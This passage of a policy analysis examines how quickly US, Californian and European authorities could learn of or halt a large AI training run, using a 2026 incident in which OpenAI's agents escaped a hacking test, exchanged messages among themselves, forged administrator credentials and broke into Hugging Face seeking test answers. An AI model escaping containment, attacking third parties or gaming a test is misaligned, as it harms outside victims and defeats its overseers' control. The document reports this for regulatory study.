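The laboratory's date is so late because California's summaries cover models in internal use. A summary sent on day 29, just before staff get access, need not mention the new model, and the next is due three months later. The wait could be longer if the laboratory has chosen a slower schedule. New York will receive similar summaries from January 2027, but they will not arrive any sooner after a run. The laboratory might also have to notify the European Commission by day 13 if its internal use counts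 as placing the model on the market, which lawyers dispute.

California does not require summaries from the start-up because its revenue is too low. The start-up's cloud provider knows that one customer has taken 100,000 chips but has no duty to tell anyone, and even the 2024 proposal would have exempted American customers. The European notice could also come later than day 13. If the start-up had planned a run just below 10^25 FLOP and decided on day 2 to go past that threshold, it would have until day 16 to send the notice.

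For the foreign company using an American cloud, the reporting date would be almost the same under the dropped US proposal and the European rule. Only the cloud provider's report under the US proposal would have had to include the run's expected end date.

For a run at a foreign company's own site, the date in the table assumes that the company follows European law. An American export licence for its chips would not normally require notice of a run, and neither would the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department abandoned in 2025.

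In every row with any warning time under current law, the warning depends on a plan to sell the model in Europe, and American law provides no warning.

### The laboratory under the 2024 federal rule

If the 2024 draft rule had been in force, the Bureau of Industry and Security would probably have known about the laboratory's cluster long before the run. This is slightly uncertain because 100,000 H100s fall just short of the draft's speed threshold at 16-bit precision, though they are well above it at 8-bit precision.

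The run's start date would have determined when the laboratory had to report it. If the run began on 15 April, a reporting date, the laboratory would have had to report it that day, with 29 days of the run left. If it began on 16 April, the notice would have been due on 15 July, 61 days after the run ended on 15 May.

Reporting dates are about 91 days apart and the run lasts 29 days, so a run that starts on a random date has roughly a one in three chance of including a reporting date. When it does, the report comes on average about two weeks before the run ends. Even if the run began on 15 April and the bureau asked for details the same day, the laboratory would have had until 15 May to answer, one day after the run ended.

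If a decision made the day before the start had to be reported within 72 hours, the notice would have arrived by day 2, leaving 27 days.

### How the July 2026 break-in became known

These dates come from legal deadlines. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gives some idea of how fast companies and authorities move in practice, and it involved a model outsiders had not known about.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off, to measure how well its models could hack. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet, but they got out through Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. They attacked Hugging Face because they guessed that it held answers to the test. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that only a few of its staff used and that it never meant to release. The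 laboratory in the table would have this kind of model on day 29.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from 8 July |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; an internal team notices at about this time | −43 |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, which they allow to continue | −11 |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of Artifactory, and shuts it down | −3 |
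| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, through a different flaw | 0 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | 3–5 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it | 8 |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert and connects its agents to the attack | 11–12 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 13 |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference of the research model | 17 |
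| 10 August | A California official answers questions at a legislative hearing | 33 |
| 26 August | METR publishes the findings of an outside investigation | 49 |
| Mid-October | News reports say the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic | About 100 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 131 |

Hugging Face, the victim, responded before OpenAI or any authority. KQED reports that it detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement when it went public on 16 July. Law enforcement therefore knew about the attack at least four days before OpenAI told Hugging Face, on 20 July, that OpenAI's agents were probably involved.

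At OpenAI, nearly eight weeks passed between the first observation in late May and the discovery on 20 July. Different people had seen different parts of the problem. One team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. A month later, on-call staff traced an alert to the same kind of activity and advised that the test could continue. OpenAI's report says that the managers responsible for incident response still did not understand how significant the messages were in early July. OpenAI also acknowledges in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

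OpenAI also changed its public description of the model. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the model a "pre-release model". A week later, the company clarified that it was an internal research prototype that was never intended for release. This matters in European law because the Commission's approach to notification depends largely on whether a developer intends to sell the model. An outsider who had read only the first description would have misjudged whether OpenAI had to notify the Commission.

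OpenAI invited the outside investigation. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at the company's offices to study how the agents had behaved and cooperated, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. It appeared five weeks after OpenAI's announcement, which is quick for an investigation of this kind but longer than the whole 29-day run.

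Regulators took longer, partly because the European Commission could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August. The Commission may also have had trouble finding a rule that applied. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month.

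California's lawsuit alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI had shut the model down almost four months before the state sued, so the state had less reason to hurry than it would have during a dangerous run. But a lawsuit that takes four months to prepare cannot replace the power to act while a dangerous run is under way.

### Why the break-in fell outside California's reporting rule

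IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone left the incident outside the rules. The public record supports the weaker claim that the threshold may have been one of two reasons the rules didn't cover it.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the news site Mission Local. Snow could have meant the amount of training compute or the seriousness of the harm.

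SB 53's incident rules apply to frontier models, so a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP would fall outside them. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to its commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not appear to have published the training compute of either. McCandlish probably could not have supplied the figure, because IT之家 also reports that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training data.

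The harm test could have excluded the incident regardless of the model's size. LawAI finds that the break-in does not fit three of the Act's four kinds of critical safety incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. LawAI thinks the break-in might meet parts of that definition but doubts that it clearly meets all of it.

Each point is arguable. The agents forged an administrator's credentials, which looks deceptive, but they fooled a program, and the Act refers to deceiving the developer. ExploitGym was designed to make models hack, but not to make them escape.

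Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would therefore bring more models under the Act, but to guarantee a report of the next such incident, the legislature would also have to change the definition of an incident. The California Department of Technology's annual review covers only the definitions of the models and developers in scope, and the department stopped taking public comments for it on 1 June, five weeks before the break-in. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

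A broader definition could have led to a much earlier report. If the break-in alone had been reportable, the 15-day deadline, counted from OpenAI's discovery on 20 July, would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after the company made it public. If the agents' unauthorised internet access in late May had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to tell the state by about 10 June, four weeks before the agents got out again.

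### The June order against Anthropic

The US government moved much faster when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

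Anthropic announced the same day that it had disabled both models for every customer, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The Commerce Department then lifted the controls and access began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

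The government issued its order no more than three days after the launch, and the company obeyed within hours. But officials already knew the model's name, its developer and roughly what it could do, and they had a legal power ready to use. Anthropic says it had worked with the US government and others for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards. The order gave no details of the government's concern, but Anthropic understood it to be a method of getting around those safeguards.

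### Applying these speeds to a hidden run

None of those advantages would exist in the laboratory case. A hidden training run also has no victim like Hugging Face, which had its own servers and logs and a strong reason to check them. OpenAI's report indicates that the company trained the research model at least partly between May and early July, while agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages. The public learned that the model existed only because it attacked another company, and might still not know about it if the agents had stayed inside their test environment.

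Known incidents are also a biased sample, because they exclude any that never became public. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The average time from event to disclosure in such cases is weak evidence of how long a company could keep a training run secret if it wanted to.

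The two episodes are more useful for estimating what happens after a notice arrives. The start-up's notice reaches the European Commission on day 13. Suppose officials decide in three days, as the Americans may have done in June, and the company takes five days to comply, as long as OpenAI took to stop its research model after tracing the attack. The run would stop on day 21, eight days before its planned end. If officials instead took as long as the Commission apparently took to question OpenAI, the start-up would by then have been using the model for more than two months.

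Five days is probably too long for a simple stop. An engineer can halt one training job in minutes, while OpenAI also had to shut down related models and preserve evidence. Finding every copy is harder. OpenAI reported that all uses of the model family were shut down by 23 July, then found another saved copy in use and shut it down on 29 July. If officials stopped the start-up's run early, the company would still have a saved copy from day 21, trained with about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Unless the order also covered saved copies, the company could use that model the same afternoon.

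The three-day decision is the most doubtful part of the estimate. In June, officials believed they had evidence of a specific danger, but the start-up's notice might contain only an estimate of its compute and how it was calculated. Officials would have to request test results, wait for them and then find a legal ground for an order.

### Who could order a run stopped

No authority in the United States or the EU has a clear, tested power to halt a training run just because it is large. Several authorities have powers they could try to use to stop one, and pending proposals would add stronger powers.

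| Authority | Power | Use against a run in progress | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Export controls on access to a model | Could exclude foreign nationals, including staff | In force; used in June 2026 against released models |
| US Commerce Department | Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act | Could restrict a dangerous model inside the company | Bill before Congress |
| Federal court, at the department's request | Order under Anthropic's draft bill | Only with evidence of an imminent and very serious risk | Draft |
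| California's Attorney General | Lawsuit and fines under SB 53 | Only after a violation, and a fine does not stop a run | In force |
| State of California | Emergency shutdown of a dangerous model | Yes, if lawmakers include unfinished models | Recommended in 2026 |
| European Commission | Corrective measures and limits on sale | Not expressly | In force since August 2026 |
| Government of the country where the chips are | Its own law | Depends on the country | Varies |

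The American government may be able to use its export power to slow or stop a training run at a laboratory that depends on foreign engineers. An order like the one in June, applied to an unfinished model, would shut out every foreign engineer working on it. But the remaining staff could lawfully continue, and the government does not appear to have tried such an order on a model in training.

Lifland and colleagues argue that the US government could today require companies to pause frontier development, with little preparation. One way would be to make companies use all their compute to serve customers until better rules were ready. Officials could order a general pause without first finding a particular run. They would still need auditors to check that companies were using their chips only to serve customers, and if a company challenged the order in court, the government would have to show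 which statute allowed it.

The foreign company on an American cloud is physically the easiest of the four holders to stop, because its American provider can cut off its access. But the 2024 proposal would have given providers 180 days to carry out restrictions on a foreign customer's account, six times the length of the run. A start-up's cloud provider could cut off the start-up just as quickly, but a lawful training run would give the provider no obvious reason to do so, and no rule requires it to act on its own suspicion.

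The United States can refuse to supply more chips to a foreign site, but that doesn't stop the chips already running there. Only the host government can order a company there to stop. If that government is training the model itself, other countries can protest, negotiate or threaten, but they have no authority to order it to stop.

Even an authority with the necessary power needs people who can judge a notice quickly. According to the Department of Technology's page, California sends both incident reports and internal-use summaries to its Cybersecurity Integration Center. Staff there may be well prepared to recognise a cyberattack, but judging an unfinished model takes different knowledge, such as how its test scores compare with those of earlier models and how much it is likely to improve with further training.

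On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had an alert, direct access to the machines and colleagues who had built the model, and they still advised that the test could continue. An official reading a short compute estimate on day 13 would have to make a similar decision with much less information.
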